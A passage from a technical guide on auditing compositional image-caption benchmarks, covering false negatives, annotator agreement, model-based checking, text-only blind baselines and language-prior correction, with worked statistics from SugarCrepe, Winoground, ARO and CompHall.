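| The caption reads naturally | One caption without its image | Could somebody have written this about a real picture? |
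| People can answer the item | Exactly what the model will get | Which caption describes the image? (with "can't say" as an option) |

An annotator checking whether a caption meant to be wrong is actually false should see it without the right one. Someone who sees both may pick the better caption even when both are true, which makes a flawed item look sound. Mixing in true captions also helps, because an annotator who learns that the answer is always "no" may stop looking at the pictures.

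Asking annotators for all the differences catches unplanned changes, such as ChatGPT's edit from two bears to a flock of ducks. Asking them for the error type also shows whether the categories are clear. If they can't agree whether "holding" is a relation or an action, separate scores for the two will mean little.

Wrong captions should sound as natural as the right ones, because a model has to choose between the two. Hsieh and colleagues tested a different comparison. For each of three edit forms, they had a person compare 100 of SugarCrepe's wrong captions with rule-made ones. For replacements, SugarCrepe's caption made more sense in 29 cases and less in 11, with 60 ties. This shows an improvement over the older method, but not whether SugarCrepe's wrong captions sound as natural as the right ones.

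New annotators should take the final test, since the earlier ones have already studied the captions. This test can reveal serious problems, as it did in the first trial of ActionLens.

### Wrong captions that are true

SugarCrepe gives the example of a picture captioned "a man and a child sitting on a sofa". If the child is a girl, replacing "child" with "girl" produces a false negative, because the new caption is still true.

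A program can find some false negatives by itself. For SCoDA, a benchmark based on Visual Genome, Gandhi and colleagues made each wrong caption by replacing one object, attribute or relation. Their filters rejected synonyms, broader and narrower terms, and pairs that look alike, such as "cup" and "mug" or "gray" and "silver". They also rejected any replacement that the image's scene graph supported. But scene graphs leave out much of what a picture shows. Dönmez and colleagues found that the graphs recorded so few relations that some of their automatically made "wrong" captions did not contradict the image.

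The cost of false negatives is easy to estimate for items with two captions. Suppose that both captions are true in a share *f* of the items, and that a perfect model guesses on those. Its expected score is

(1 − *f*) + *f* / 2 = 1 − *f* / 2

If *f* is 5%, the perfect model scores 97.5%. More wrong captions per item make this worse. If an item has four wrong captions and each has an independent 5% chance of being true, a model that picks at random among the true captions is expected to score

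(1 − 0.95⁵) / (5 × 0.05) ≈ 90.5%

Instead of guessing, the model may consistently prefer the caption labelled wrong. For example, a model that recognises a girl in the image may choose "girl" over "child" because it is more specific. If the model chose the caption labelled wrong on every false negative in the two-caption test, it would score 95%.

False negatives matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Evidence of this comes from image classification, where the equivalent fault is a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures selected because earlier models had failed on them. In the part taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about half of the best model's errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Accepting both the corrected and the original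 labels raised the model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%.

Selecting items because models fail on them also selects faulty items. This can happen in a compositional benchmark if its makers keep only the captions that fool a model, so they should check the items again afterward.

Label errors can also change which model looks best. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in a picture, and removed the ambiguous questions. Some models near the top of the original ranking, including InternVL2.5-8B, fell to the bottom. The errors were unevenly distributed between "yes" and "no" answers, so they lowered some models' scores more than others.

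### Measuring agreement between annotators

Several people should judge each item, since one person may misread a caption or overlook a detail. The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people give the same answer, but this can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two annotators each decide whether ten captions are true or false. The table shows two possible results.

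| | Both say "false" | Both say "true" | They disagree | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false captions | 8 | 0 | 2 (each says "true" once) | 80% | −0.06 |
| Evenly mixed captions | 4 | 4 | 2 (each says "true" once) | 80% | 0.62 |

Krippendorff's alpha, in the last column, corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, here 2 out of 10. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected between two judgements drawn at random from all 20. In the first row, 18 of the judgements are "false" and 2 are "true". This gives 18 × 2 = 36 mixed pairs out of 190, so *D*ₑ is 0.19 and alpha is slightly below zero. The second row has 10 × 10 = 100 mixed pairs, so *D*ₑ is 0.53 and alpha is 0.62. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

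The check was meant to find true captions, but the annotators in the first row never agreed on which captions were true. In a benchmark with few false negatives, annotators can therefore agree on most items and still disagree about which ones are faulty.

Gandhi and colleagues used alpha when they checked SCoDA. Three annotators answered the same random sample, about 1% of the questions, without knowing which caption was right. They could also answer "Can't Say", which made up 3% to 4% of the answers and counted as wrong.

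| What people chose between | Questions | Accuracy | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full captions | 245 | 94.1% | 0.77 |
| Two short captions about one part | 245 | 93.8% | 0.86 |
| One right and four wrong captions | 822 | 93.3% | 0.83 |

These figures show that people can answer most of the questions, but they don't give the rate of false negatives. The annotators chose the caption that *best* described the image, so they may have answered correctly even when the other caption was also true. Some of their errors may also have been careless mistakes on valid items.

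Alpha gives some evidence about which explanation is more likely. If two people are each right 94% of the time and err independently, they will choose different captions in about 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11% of cases. Random choices would differ in 50% of cases, so alpha would be about 0.77, which is the value for the full captions. The higher alpha for the short captions suggests that the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, which points to faulty or unclear items. This calculation ignores "Can't Say" and assumes the right caption was equally likely to appear in either position.

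### What a small sample can miss

The largest of the three samples has 822 questions. With the formula used earlier for model scores, its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.933 × 0.067 / 822) ≈ 0.017

If people had answered all 82,200 questions of this kind, their accuracy would probably have been between about 91.6% and 95.0%. For a sample of 245, the margin of error is about 3 points.

This is precise enough for an overall figure, but a sample may miss a rare fault completely. Suppose that one question in a thousand has a certain fault, or about 82 in the full set. The chance that none of them is in the sample is

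0.999⁸²² ≈ 44%

If the annotators find no examples of a fault in 822 questions, they can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that it affects fewer than about 3 / 822 = 0.36% of all the questions, which could still be almost 300.

Rare categories are a similar problem. Only 21 of ARO's relation items use "eating", and a random 1% sample would have an 81% chance of including none of them. The benchmark could then include a separate score for "eating" based entirely on unchecked items.

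A better plan is to draw a fixed number of items from each error type, even if some types are much larger. Gandhi and colleagues instead sampled by caption structure, with one group, for example, containing captions that have objects and attributes but no relations. They also report human accuracy by caption structure, so their results don't show whether questions with a changed relation are faulty more often than those with a changed object. For a benchmark of a few thousand items, checking all of them is safer.

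### Winoground's human baseline

Thrush and colleagues measured how well people do on Winoground by showing crowd workers one image and one caption at a time and asking "Does the caption match the image?" At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 combinations. To qualify, workers had to pass a ten-question test, on which they could correct one mistake but failed if they made a second.

The researchers used the share of "yes" answers as the human similarity score for each pair, then calculated results the same way as for models. The text score is the percentage of groups where both images get the right caption, the image score is the percentage where both captions get the right image, and the group score is the percentage where both conditions are met. People scored 89.5% on text, 88.5% on image and 85.5% on group.

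These scores probably underestimate what people can do. In one group, the two captions are "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" and "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". One picture shows a child looking through the glass, and the other shows the child holding it to one side. All ten workers accepted the first caption for both pictures, so its two scores were tied, which counts as a failure. Someone who saw both pictures would probably have matched them correctly, because the second caption fits the child looking through the glass much better.

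Other results fit this explanation. People had a group score of only 41% on groups that need a non-literal reading or depend on an ambiguous phrase, but 91% on groups whose photographs came from the same series. Those photographs look very similar, but their captions are usually clear. Thrush and colleagues expected higher scores if people saw all four parts of a group at once, or if many more people judged each pair.

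The human scores are therefore not an upper limit for models. A model with a group score of 90% might not understand images and sentences better than people, especially if it could compare both captions in one prompt. Thrush and colleagues' 95% interval for the human group score is also wide, from 74% to 97%, because they calculated it from only four scores, one for each quarter of the benchmark.

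### What the re-annotation of Winoground found

Many Winoground groups are difficult for reasons other than composition. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, went through the benchmark four times. After a quick first look, one researcher examined every group and took 29 pages of notes, from which the team developed six tags. The same researcher then assigned the tags, the others checked them, and they discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

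Five of the tags mark an added difficulty. The sixth marks groups that may be easier because they don't require composition, for example when the words form an idiom in one caption. A group can have several tags, and 171 of the 400 have none. The table shows how CLIP did on each set.

| Tag | Example | Groups | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not compositional | "shedding its leaves" and "leaves its shedding" | 30 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
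| Ambiguous caption | "the person with the kids is sitting", true of both pictures | 46 | 30.4% | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Hard to see | Telling apart two people's eye colours | 38 | 15.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusual image | A sad lollipop and a surprised one | 56 | 25.0% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Unusual wording | "the brave in the face of fear" | 50 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Complex reasoning | Working out from the steam which cup somebody filled first | 78 | 24.4% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
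| No tag | "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug" | 171 | 30.4% | 11.1% | 8.2% |

Guessing gives 25% for the text and image scores and 16.7% for the group score. CLIP scored above chance on all three only for the groups that don't require composition. It solved none of the 38 groups with details that are hard to see, and Diwan and colleagues suspect its low-resolution input may lack the necessary information. UNITER, a joint model, scored nearly as high on text for these groups (31.6%) as for the untagged ones (35.7%), so this difficulty may not affect every model equally.

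The ambiguous groups support the suspicion about the human baseline. If a caption is true of both pictures, someone who answers every yes-or-no question correctly says "yes" to both, so the group's image score is zero. The 46 ambiguous groups make up 11.5% of the benchmark, and people failed 10.5% of the groups on the text score and 11.5% on the image score. Ambiguity could therefore explain most of the points people lost, although the totals alone don't prove that the groups they failed were the ambiguous ones.

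CLIP scored about as badly on the untagged groups as on the whole benchmark, where Thrush and colleagues had measured text, image and group scores of 30.8%, 10.5% and 8.0%. The added difficulties therefore can't be the main reason it did poorly. Anyone testing composition with Winoground should still report the untagged groups separately, even though having only 171 groups leaves a margin of error of about 7 points on CLIP's text score.

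Diwan and colleagues also tested whether the models could match the pictures to the captions at all. They had each model rank all 800 captions for every image and counted how often the right one was in the top two. A model could succeed without telling the two captions of a group apart, by ranking both above the other 798. CLIP managed this for 47.9% of the images and LXMERT for only 6.9%, so for many images the models had trouble with more than word order.

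In another experiment, Diwan and colleagues paraphrased the captions so that the two in a group no longer had the same words, and combined the paraphrases' scores with those of the originals. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75%. For LXMERT and UNITER, a simple classifier could usually separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other. They concluded that the main difficulty is probably connecting the meaning of the text with the image, rather than understanding the text.

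### Using a model as the checker

Checking every item by hand is expensive for sets as large as SCoDA or *Auto-Comp*, so many benchmark makers use a generative model for part of the work. In *Auto-Comp*, a model checks whether each generated image matches its caption, and its results agreed with experts' judgments in over 94% of cases.

Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many images were faulty. If 5% of the items are faulty, a checker that approves everything agrees with a perfect human judge 95% of the time but finds no faults. Benchmark makers should report how many of the faulty items the checker caught and how many sound ones it rejected.

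Two statistical tests offer a stricter way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced one that needs only a modest number of human-labelled examples. On ten datasets, some with images, language models could sometimes replace people, depending on the model and the wording of the instructions. However, this test requires the same people to label all the examples, but crowd workers usually each see a different selection.

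*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws random items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one of the human labels with the model's. If this does not meaningfully lower agreement among the labels, the test supports using the model. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed in about half of the setups. The result depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes for objects needs a separate test for relations. About 100 items were often enough, which makes the test affordable.

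*PerceptionRubrics* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8 to draft long image descriptions through a voting process, and people then corrected them. The annotators found the drafts surprisingly good, but subtle errors in prepositions were common. A checker with the same weakness could miss a false negative in which only a preposition, such as "on" or "beside", has changed.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in the full sample from ImageNet-Hard. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, they missed almost all the wrong labels. If false negatives made up 5% of the items in a two-caption benchmark and a checker found two thirds of them, about 1.7% of the remaining items would be faulty, and a perfect model would score about 99.1%. That would be a useful improvement, but a checker that performed as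 the judges did on ImageNet-A would leave the benchmark almost unchanged.

The checker's mistakes can also bias the benchmark. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) warns that a benchmark labelled by the models it evaluates may measure consistency with those models instead of ability. Suppose a checker answers 90% of the sound items correctly, and the benchmark's maker discards every item where the checker's answer differs from the intended one. The checker would then score 100% on the remaining sound items, and related models that make similar mistakes would also score higher. The discarded items would probably include many of the hardest tests of binding.

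Makers can reduce this bias by choosing a checker from a different model family than the models they plan to test, and by sending disputed items to people instead of discarding them. People should also review a random sample of the items the checker approved, because any false negatives it accepted won't be among the disputed items.

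## Testing whether items can be answered without the image

Some wrong captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", can be rejected without seeing the image. Annotators can miss this flaw when they check that each wrong caption is false, because they have the image in front of them. A blind baseline is the accuracy of a system that receives an item's text but not its image. If this accuracy is well above chance, a high score on the same items is weak evidence that an image-text model understands composition.

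Other kinds of image tests have this problem too. *MMGist* (2026) gave language models the questions from popular benchmarks without the images. The models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, which is about diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. General knowledge explains some of those answers. Caption tests rarely depend on facts, so the clues that reveal their answers come mostly from how their makers wrote the wrong captions.

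### Clues in the wrong captions

Rule-based editing often produces captions that describe nonsensical scenes. Hsieh and colleagues found "Empty zebras" and "Sheep is hardwood" in VL-CheckList, and "Ground in a basket on the flowers" in CREPE. Shuffled and negated captions also tend to be ungrammatical, as in CREPE's "There is a words." Length is a third clue to which caption is wrong, since adding an object makes it longer.

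Hsieh and colleagues used two text-only models to test how well the first two clues identify the correct caption. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other, which they call Grammar, scores how grammatical a sentence is. Each model picks the caption with the higher score. The table compares them with 17 CLIP models on ten tasks.

| Task | Guessing | Vera | Grammar | Best of 17 CLIP models |
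|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replacement | 16.7% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swap | 16.7% | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7% | 66.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relation | 50% | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attribute | 50% | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, COCO word order | 20% | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, Flickr word order | 20% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| VL-CheckList, object | 50% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
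| VL-CheckList, attribute | 50% | 74.0% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relation | 50% | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

On nine of the ten tasks, at least one text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models. The exception is VL-CheckList's object task, where Vera still scored 82.5% without the image.

The Grammar model did best on shuffled captions and Vera did best on everything else, so a benchmark maker who tested only for bad grammar would have missed most of the problem. Grammar scored 9.8% on CREPE's negated captions, well below chance, so it tended to score wrong captions higher than the true one. That tendency can also help identify the true caption without the image. In a test with two captions, for example, reversing the choices of a system that is right 10% of the time makes it right 90% of the time.

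### Adversarial refinement on a small grid

Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT for fluent, sensible captions when they made SugarCrepe, but this did not guarantee that the true and false captions would score equally well. They therefore removed items until neither text-only model could beat chance, a step they call adversarial refinement. For each item with true caption *p* and wrong caption *n*, they computed two score gaps:

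*g*₁ = Vera(*p*) − Vera(*n*)

*g*₂ = Grammar(*p*) − Grammar(*n*)

If Vera gives the true caption 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, and Grammar gives them 0.85 and 0.90, the gaps are 0.4 and −0.05, so Vera would pick the right caption and Grammar the wrong one. The two gaps place each item at a point on a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The procedure divides the square into cells and pairs each cell with its mirror image on the opposite side of the centre. It keeps all the items in the emptier cell of each pair and draws an equal number at random from the fuller one.

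Here is the procedure for 100 invented items and only four cells:

| | *g*₂ below zero | *g*₂ above zero |
|---|---|---|
| *g*₁ above zero | 25 items, keep 15 | 50 items, keep 10 |
| *g*₁ below zero | 10 items, keep 10 | 15 items, keep 15 |

Before refinement, Vera is right on 75 of the 100 items and Grammar on 65. Afterward, 50 items remain, and each model is right on 25 of them.

Four cells are too few, however. Suppose the 15 items remaining in the upper left cell all have gaps of 0.6 and −0.1, and the 15 in the lower right all have gaps of −0.1 and 0.6. Each model alone is right on half of these 30 items, but the two gaps always sum to 0.5, so a system that adds the scores gets all 30 right. SugarCrepe uses a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.02 wide, so it keeps an item with gaps of 0.6 and −0.1 only if another has gaps of about −0.6 and 0.1. Adding the scores then gets one of the two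 items right and the other wrong.

After refinement, Vera and Grammar scored between 49% and 50% on each of SugarCrepe's seven types. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that models might still use clues that Vera and Grammar don't measure.

### The audit of 17 benchmarks

In an audit two years later, Udandarao and colleagues found four such biases. Wrong captions may be less plausible than true ones, or differ from them in length. True captions from COCO have a style that a model can learn from other COCO captions. When a benchmark uses generated images as the wrong images, they may be easy to tell from photographs.

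To test for the text biases, they first used LLaMA2-13B, a language model that cannot process images. It reads a caption *C* as a series of tokens *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability based on the tokens before it. The logarithm of the whole caption's probability is a sum:

log P(*C*) = Σ log P(*c*ᵢ | *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ₋₁)

Udandarao and colleagues chose the caption with the higher likelihood, measured in two ways:

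*L*unnorm(*C*) = log P(*C*)

*L*norm(*C*) = log P(*C*) / |*C*|

where |*C*| is the number of tokens. Every extra token adds a negative number to the sum, so the unnormalised version favours short captions. The normalised version averages over tokens and mainly measures plausibility.

Unnormalised and length-normalised scores can rank captions differently. For example, a true caption of 10 tokens might have a log-likelihood of −30, and a wrong one might add "and a dog", three tokens with a log-likelihood of −2 each. The true caption then has the higher total (−30 against −36), but the wrong one has the higher average per token (about −2.8 against −3.0).

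The second blind system, BlindCap, is a captioning model that Udandarao and colleagues trained on web data. The version shown below was trained on images and captions but tested on captions alone. They also fine-tuned a copy on COCO. The table gives the results on SugarCrepe.

| Type | CLIP, with image | LLaMA, normalised | LLaMA, unnormalised | BlindCap | BlindCap tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
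| Replace object | 90.9% | 43.2% | 46.3% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| Replace attribute | 80.0% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% |
| Replace relation | 69.2% | 63.6% | 67.4% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| Swap objects | 61.4% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Swap attributes | 64.0% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Add object | 77.2% | 16.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Add attribute | 68.2% | 51.6% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
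| Average | 72.9% | 52.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% | 82.4% |

The tuned captioner averaged 82.4% without any image, almost 10 points more than CLIP. Tuning on COCO helped most with replaced objects, where it added 13 points. The true captions were written by people for COCO, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so familiarity with COCO's style probably helps a model recognise the true captions.

A blind baseline averaged over all item types can hide strong clues that work in opposite directions. LLaMA's normalised average of 52.5% is close to chance, but it includes 71.5% on swapped attributes and 16.3% on added objects. Reversing its choices on added objects would give 83.7%.

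Udandarao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two kinds of captions are in a whole benchmark of *B* items:

Lik-Diff = (1 / *B*) Σ [*L*unnorm(true caption) − *L*unnorm(wrong caption)]

A benchmark with balanced captions should score near zero. Of the 12 measured, ARO, CREPE, VL-CheckList, VALSE, SugarCrepe and ColorFoil were furthest from zero. Opposite clues can cancel out in this average too, so a benchmark that scores near zero may still contain them.

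On VALSE's action swaps, LLaMA scored 88.6% using the unnormalised likelihood, compared with 68.6% for CLIP. Some swaps produce implausible captions, such as "A ball throws a tennis player", which a language model can reject without the image. On action replacements, where the verbs were chosen to fit the sentence, LLaMA's better score was 69.6%, compared with 75.6% for CLIP. Swapping roles without checking plausibility can therefore produce a worse test than replacing the verb carefully. On VL-CheckList, the best text-only average was 79.2%, compared with 71.6% for CLIP.

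The audit also shows that a single filter does little to prevent models from answering items without the image. The Grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used to refine SugarCrepe averaged 52.7% in the audit. Two models from the same family, trained to compare pairs of sentences rather than judge grammar, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. Flan-T5-XL, a larger language model, averaged 79.5% and reached 97.2% on added objects.

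In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) also tested Flan-T5-XL on SugarCrepe, where it scored only 40.9% on additions. Different treatment of length is the most likely explanation. A low blind score is reassuring only if the tester tried more than one scoring rule.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and wrong captions from the same kind of source, offering several captions per item, and requiring models to match several images and captions at once. Adding wrong captions lowers the score expected from guessing, but it does not remove clues in the wording that give away the answer. CREPE's items have six options, and Vera still solved 70.8% of the swaps.

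### CompHall: new questions with an old flaw

Generative models can answer questions as well as choose captions, and question templates can leave the same clues. The benchmark CompHall is an example. Chodavarapu (2026) built its 2,860 questions automatically from COCO and Visual Genome annotations in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* Each question has a correct answer, a "near" wrong answer that changes one element and a "far" wrong answer that is further from the truth.

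| Type | Question | Right | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where is the person relative to the car? | right of | left of | above |
| Attribute | What color is the handle? | blue | green | orange |
| Counting | How many cars can you see? | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Part-whole | How are the man and the pants related? | man wears pants | pants wear man | man wears Wii remote |

The near and far answers should show what kind of mistake a model makes. For example, choosing "left of" suggests that it found the person and the car but confused their positions. A program removed questions with duplicate options or giveaway words such as "obviously", but no person checked the questions. Most people would have noticed impossible descriptions, such as pants wearing a man.

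Chodavarapu then replaced each picture with a plain gray one. The main test set had only 31 part-whole questions, so he used the same generator to make 500 more. The table shows accuracy with the real picture, then with the gray one. Random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

| Type | Questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 148 | 28.4%, 31.8% | 50.7%, 43.9% | 40.5%, 33.8% |
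| Attribute | 105 | 56.2%, 34.3% | 84.8%, 57.1% | 83.8%, 52.4% |
| Counting | 139 | 30.9%, 28.8% | 41.0%, 33.8% | 45.3%, 23.7% |
| Part-whole | 500 | 67.0%, 65.6% | 90.6%, 86.8% | 94.8%, 92.8% |

The pictures contributed almost nothing to the models' scores on part-whole relations, the category where they scored highest. Across six open models and two prompt wordings, accuracy on the 500 questions was 66% to 95% with a gray image and 67% to 95% with the real one. Under the second wording, every model did better with the gray image. The real picture raised InternVL3's counting accuracy by 22 points, but the attribute questions were the only ones on which all three models in the table gained that much. Even on those, Qwen2.5-VL scored well above chance without the picture, perhaps because many objects have a usual colour.

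The wording also changed the blind baseline. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65.6% on the part-whole questions with a gray image under the first prompt and 90.2% under the second.

The near answers were less informative than intended. Under the second prompt, Idefics2-8B chose the opposite direction in 64% of its spatial errors with the real picture and 66% with the gray one. The preference for "left" when the answer is "right" therefore did not depend on the image, so this error pattern is poor evidence of a binding failure.

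A blank gray image is still an image, so models can answer counting questions about it. Chodavarapu also tested models on CV-Bench, whose counting questions always include "0" as an option. Given a blank image, the models answered "0" to between 32% and 99% of these questions. That answer is sensible for a blank image but almost never right for the original one, so the models' very low blind scores don't show that the questions lack text clues.

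### Having a clue and using it

A text-only system's success on an item shows that the text contains a usable clue, but a particular image-text model may not use it. A contrastive model such as CLIP is not trained to judge whether a sentence is likely, so it may ignore even an obvious clue.

ARO's word order test provides good evidence for this objection. Lin and colleagues found that BLIP's captioning component picked the right COCO caption in 98.6% of cases when a noise image replaced the photograph. With the real photograph, CLIP was right in only 46.0% of cases and two newer versions in about 25%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. CLIP evidently fell far short of using the text clue fully, so the clue can't have inflated its score by much. Text clues are a much stronger reason to doubt high scores than low ones.

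In the same test, BLIP's caption-writing part does depend on the clue. It scored 99.4% with the photograph, but only 32.4% after a correction for how likely each caption is in general. Without the additional test that left out the photograph, the first score would look like near-perfect understanding of word order.

Whether a textual clue matters depends on the model, so testers should run each model without the image, in addition to a few standard text-only systems. *HumanVQA* (2026) did this for 960 questions about images. GPT-6-Luna answered 88.4% correctly with the image and 54.3% without it. The paper then recomputed its main measure for each model using only the questions that model had missed without the image, which left 378 for GPT-6-Luna.

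The same method works for error types. If a model scores well on relation items that it can't solve without the image, text clues probably don't explain the score. However, the text favours the wrong caption in some of these items, so the score may underestimate how well the model would do on a balanced set.

### Dividing out the language prior

Lin and colleagues proposed correcting the scores instead of the items. A generative model can give the probability P(*t* | *i*) of writing caption *t* for image *i*. This depends partly on the image and partly on how common the caption is in general, which they call the language prior, P(*t*). They divide it out:

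*s*(*i*, *t*) = P(*t* | *i*) / P(*t*)^α

The strength α ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). P(*t* | *i*) here is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, which keeps caption length from dominating. P(*t*) is the model's average score for the caption over many unrelated images. Lin and colleagues found that one to three images of random noise work about as well as thousands of training images.

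One of their examples is a picture of people posing in a kitchen, with "people are cooking in a kitchen" as the wrong caption. Cooking is the more common description. Suppose a model gives the cooking caption 0.025 with the picture and 0.020 without it, and gives the posing caption 0.020 with the picture and 0.005 without it. Without correction, the wrong caption scores higher. Full correction divides each caption's score with the picture by its score without it. Cooking then gets 0.025 / 0.020 = 1.25 and posing gets 0.020 / 0.005 = 4, so the true caption scores higher.

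The table shows BLIP's results. For the tuned column, Lin and colleagues chose the α that worked best on validation data.

| Test | Noise image only | α = 0 | α = 1 | Tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relation | 87.6% | 89.1% | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| ARO, attribute | 80.7% | 95.3% | 87.9% | 95.4% |
| SugarCrepe, replace | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| SugarCrepe, swap | 77.1% | 91.0% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
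| SugarCrepe, add | 70.9% | 91.0% | 85.9% | 97.4% |
| Winoground, text score | Not reported | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.6% |

Full correction lowered BLIP's score by 21 points on ARO's relation items but by only 7 on its attribute items. Without the correction, BLIP's grasp of relations would therefore have looked much closer to its grasp of attributes than it probably is.

The tuned scores are less useful for judging understanding because tuning selects whatever correction strength gives the highest accuracy, which on ARO leaves the helpful clue in place. Full correction can go too far, since dividing by a small P(*t*) can give rare captions too much credit. This may explain some of the drop. Reporting the results for α = 0 and α = 1 side by side shows roughly how much they depend on the prior.

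The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to whole captions. It does not apply to CLIP's cosine similarity, and it usually cannot be used with models whose providers return only finished text.

### Balancing the captions or adding a second image

Balancing a benchmark against several text models makes it less likely that a text clue missed by one of them will remain. Gandhi and colleagues balanced SCoDA against Vera, a grammar model and GPT-2 Large, separately for each error type, and kept only 27% to 45% of the questions in its main comparison. Before balancing, GPT-2 favoured the true caption in 74% to 75% of full-caption pairs with a changed relation, but in only 56% to 62% of those with a changed object. An unbalanced set would therefore have made relations look easier than they are.

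Balancing works only against the clues that the chosen models detect. The audit's results suggest testing the finished set with a fourth model that was not used in the filtering, preferably one tuned on the source of the true captions.

Adding a second image means that a fixed preference for one caption no longer improves the score, whatever causes the preference. A system that cannot see the images chooses the same caption for both and fails every group, while random guessing would pass a quarter of them.

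A model that can tell the two pictures apart may still fail because it prefers the caption that is much more common. This is probably why the language-prior correction raised BLIP's text score on Winoground but lowered its scores on ARO. LLaVA-1.5's text score on Winoground also rose, from 36.3% to 44.3%. The correction could not change its image score, which stayed at 37.0%, because P(*t*) is the same for both pictures when the caption doesn't change.

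Two images from different sources introduce clues of their own. *CompoSET* reports that paired images in earlier benchmarks differ in 97% of their pixels on average, compared with 8% in its own edited pairs. A second image of the same scene is therefore the strongest of these remedies, but also the most expensive, and it works best with captions that are already balanced.

### Reporting blind baselines by error type

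Lucky guesses can make a sound benchmark look flawed. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on questions without their images. For 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one model answered correctly, but five models guessing independently would have done so for 69.9%. For yes/no questions, the guessing rate is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%, so deleting every question that any of five models got right would remove almost all of them.

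Repeating the test helps distinguish lucky guesses from items a model can consistently answer without the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a blind model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times.

The instructions also affect scores. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 generally scored lower without images when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was simply asked the question. A tester who used only the first kind of prompt could underestimate how much the text helps a model answer.

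The following procedure takes these problems into account:

1. Run several text-only systems on the captions. They should include caption length, both likelihood scores, a plausibility model, a grammar model and a captioner tuned on the source of the true captions. At least one should have played no part in filtering the items.
2. Train a text classifier on some of the items and test it on items about other images. Dönmez and colleagues trained BERT this way while developing HNC, and its accuracy was about 66% when their rules for choosing replacements were looser. A trained classifier can pick up habits of one benchmark, such as a favourite replacement word, that a general language model would miss.
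3. Run every model under evaluation without the image. If it accepts text alone, remove the image and also try a gray one. Publish the exact wording of the prompt, and try versions with and without a request to guess.
4. For questions with answer options, also test the options alone, as *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) does. This shows whether the clue is in the question or in the answers. Vary the order of the options and repeat each item several times.
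5. For each combination of error type and edit form, report the number of items, the guessing level, the strongest text-only score, and the evaluated model's scores with and without the image, with margins of error. Treat a score well below chance as a clue too. Choose the strongest text-only system on half of the items and report its score on the other half, because the best of many systems can beat chance by luck.
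6. Report how much the image adds. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CompHall, in the table above, this is 28 points for attributes, 7 each for spatial relations and counting, and 4 for part-whole relations.
7. Recompute each model's score on the items that it repeatedly missed blind, and state how many remain. If the image adds little to a high score for some error type, leave that type out of any overall score for compositional understanding until somebody has rewritten its items.

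## Computing the scores and knowing what chance gives

When each item has one image and two captions, accuracy is the share of items in which the model gives the true caption the higher score. Random scoring gives an accuracy of 1/2, or 1/*k* when each item has *k* captions and only one is true.

Chance accuracy depends on the scoring rule as well as the number of captions. SugarCrepe++, a successor to SugarCrepe, adds a second true caption in different words. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains that a model solves an item only if both true captions outrank the wrong one. Random scores put the wrong caption last in a third of cases, so chance is 33.3%. *CompoSET* lists it as 50%, which would be correct if the wrong caption had to rank below only one true caption.

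### Text, image and group scores

Winoground's groups have two images and two captions, so a model produces four scores:

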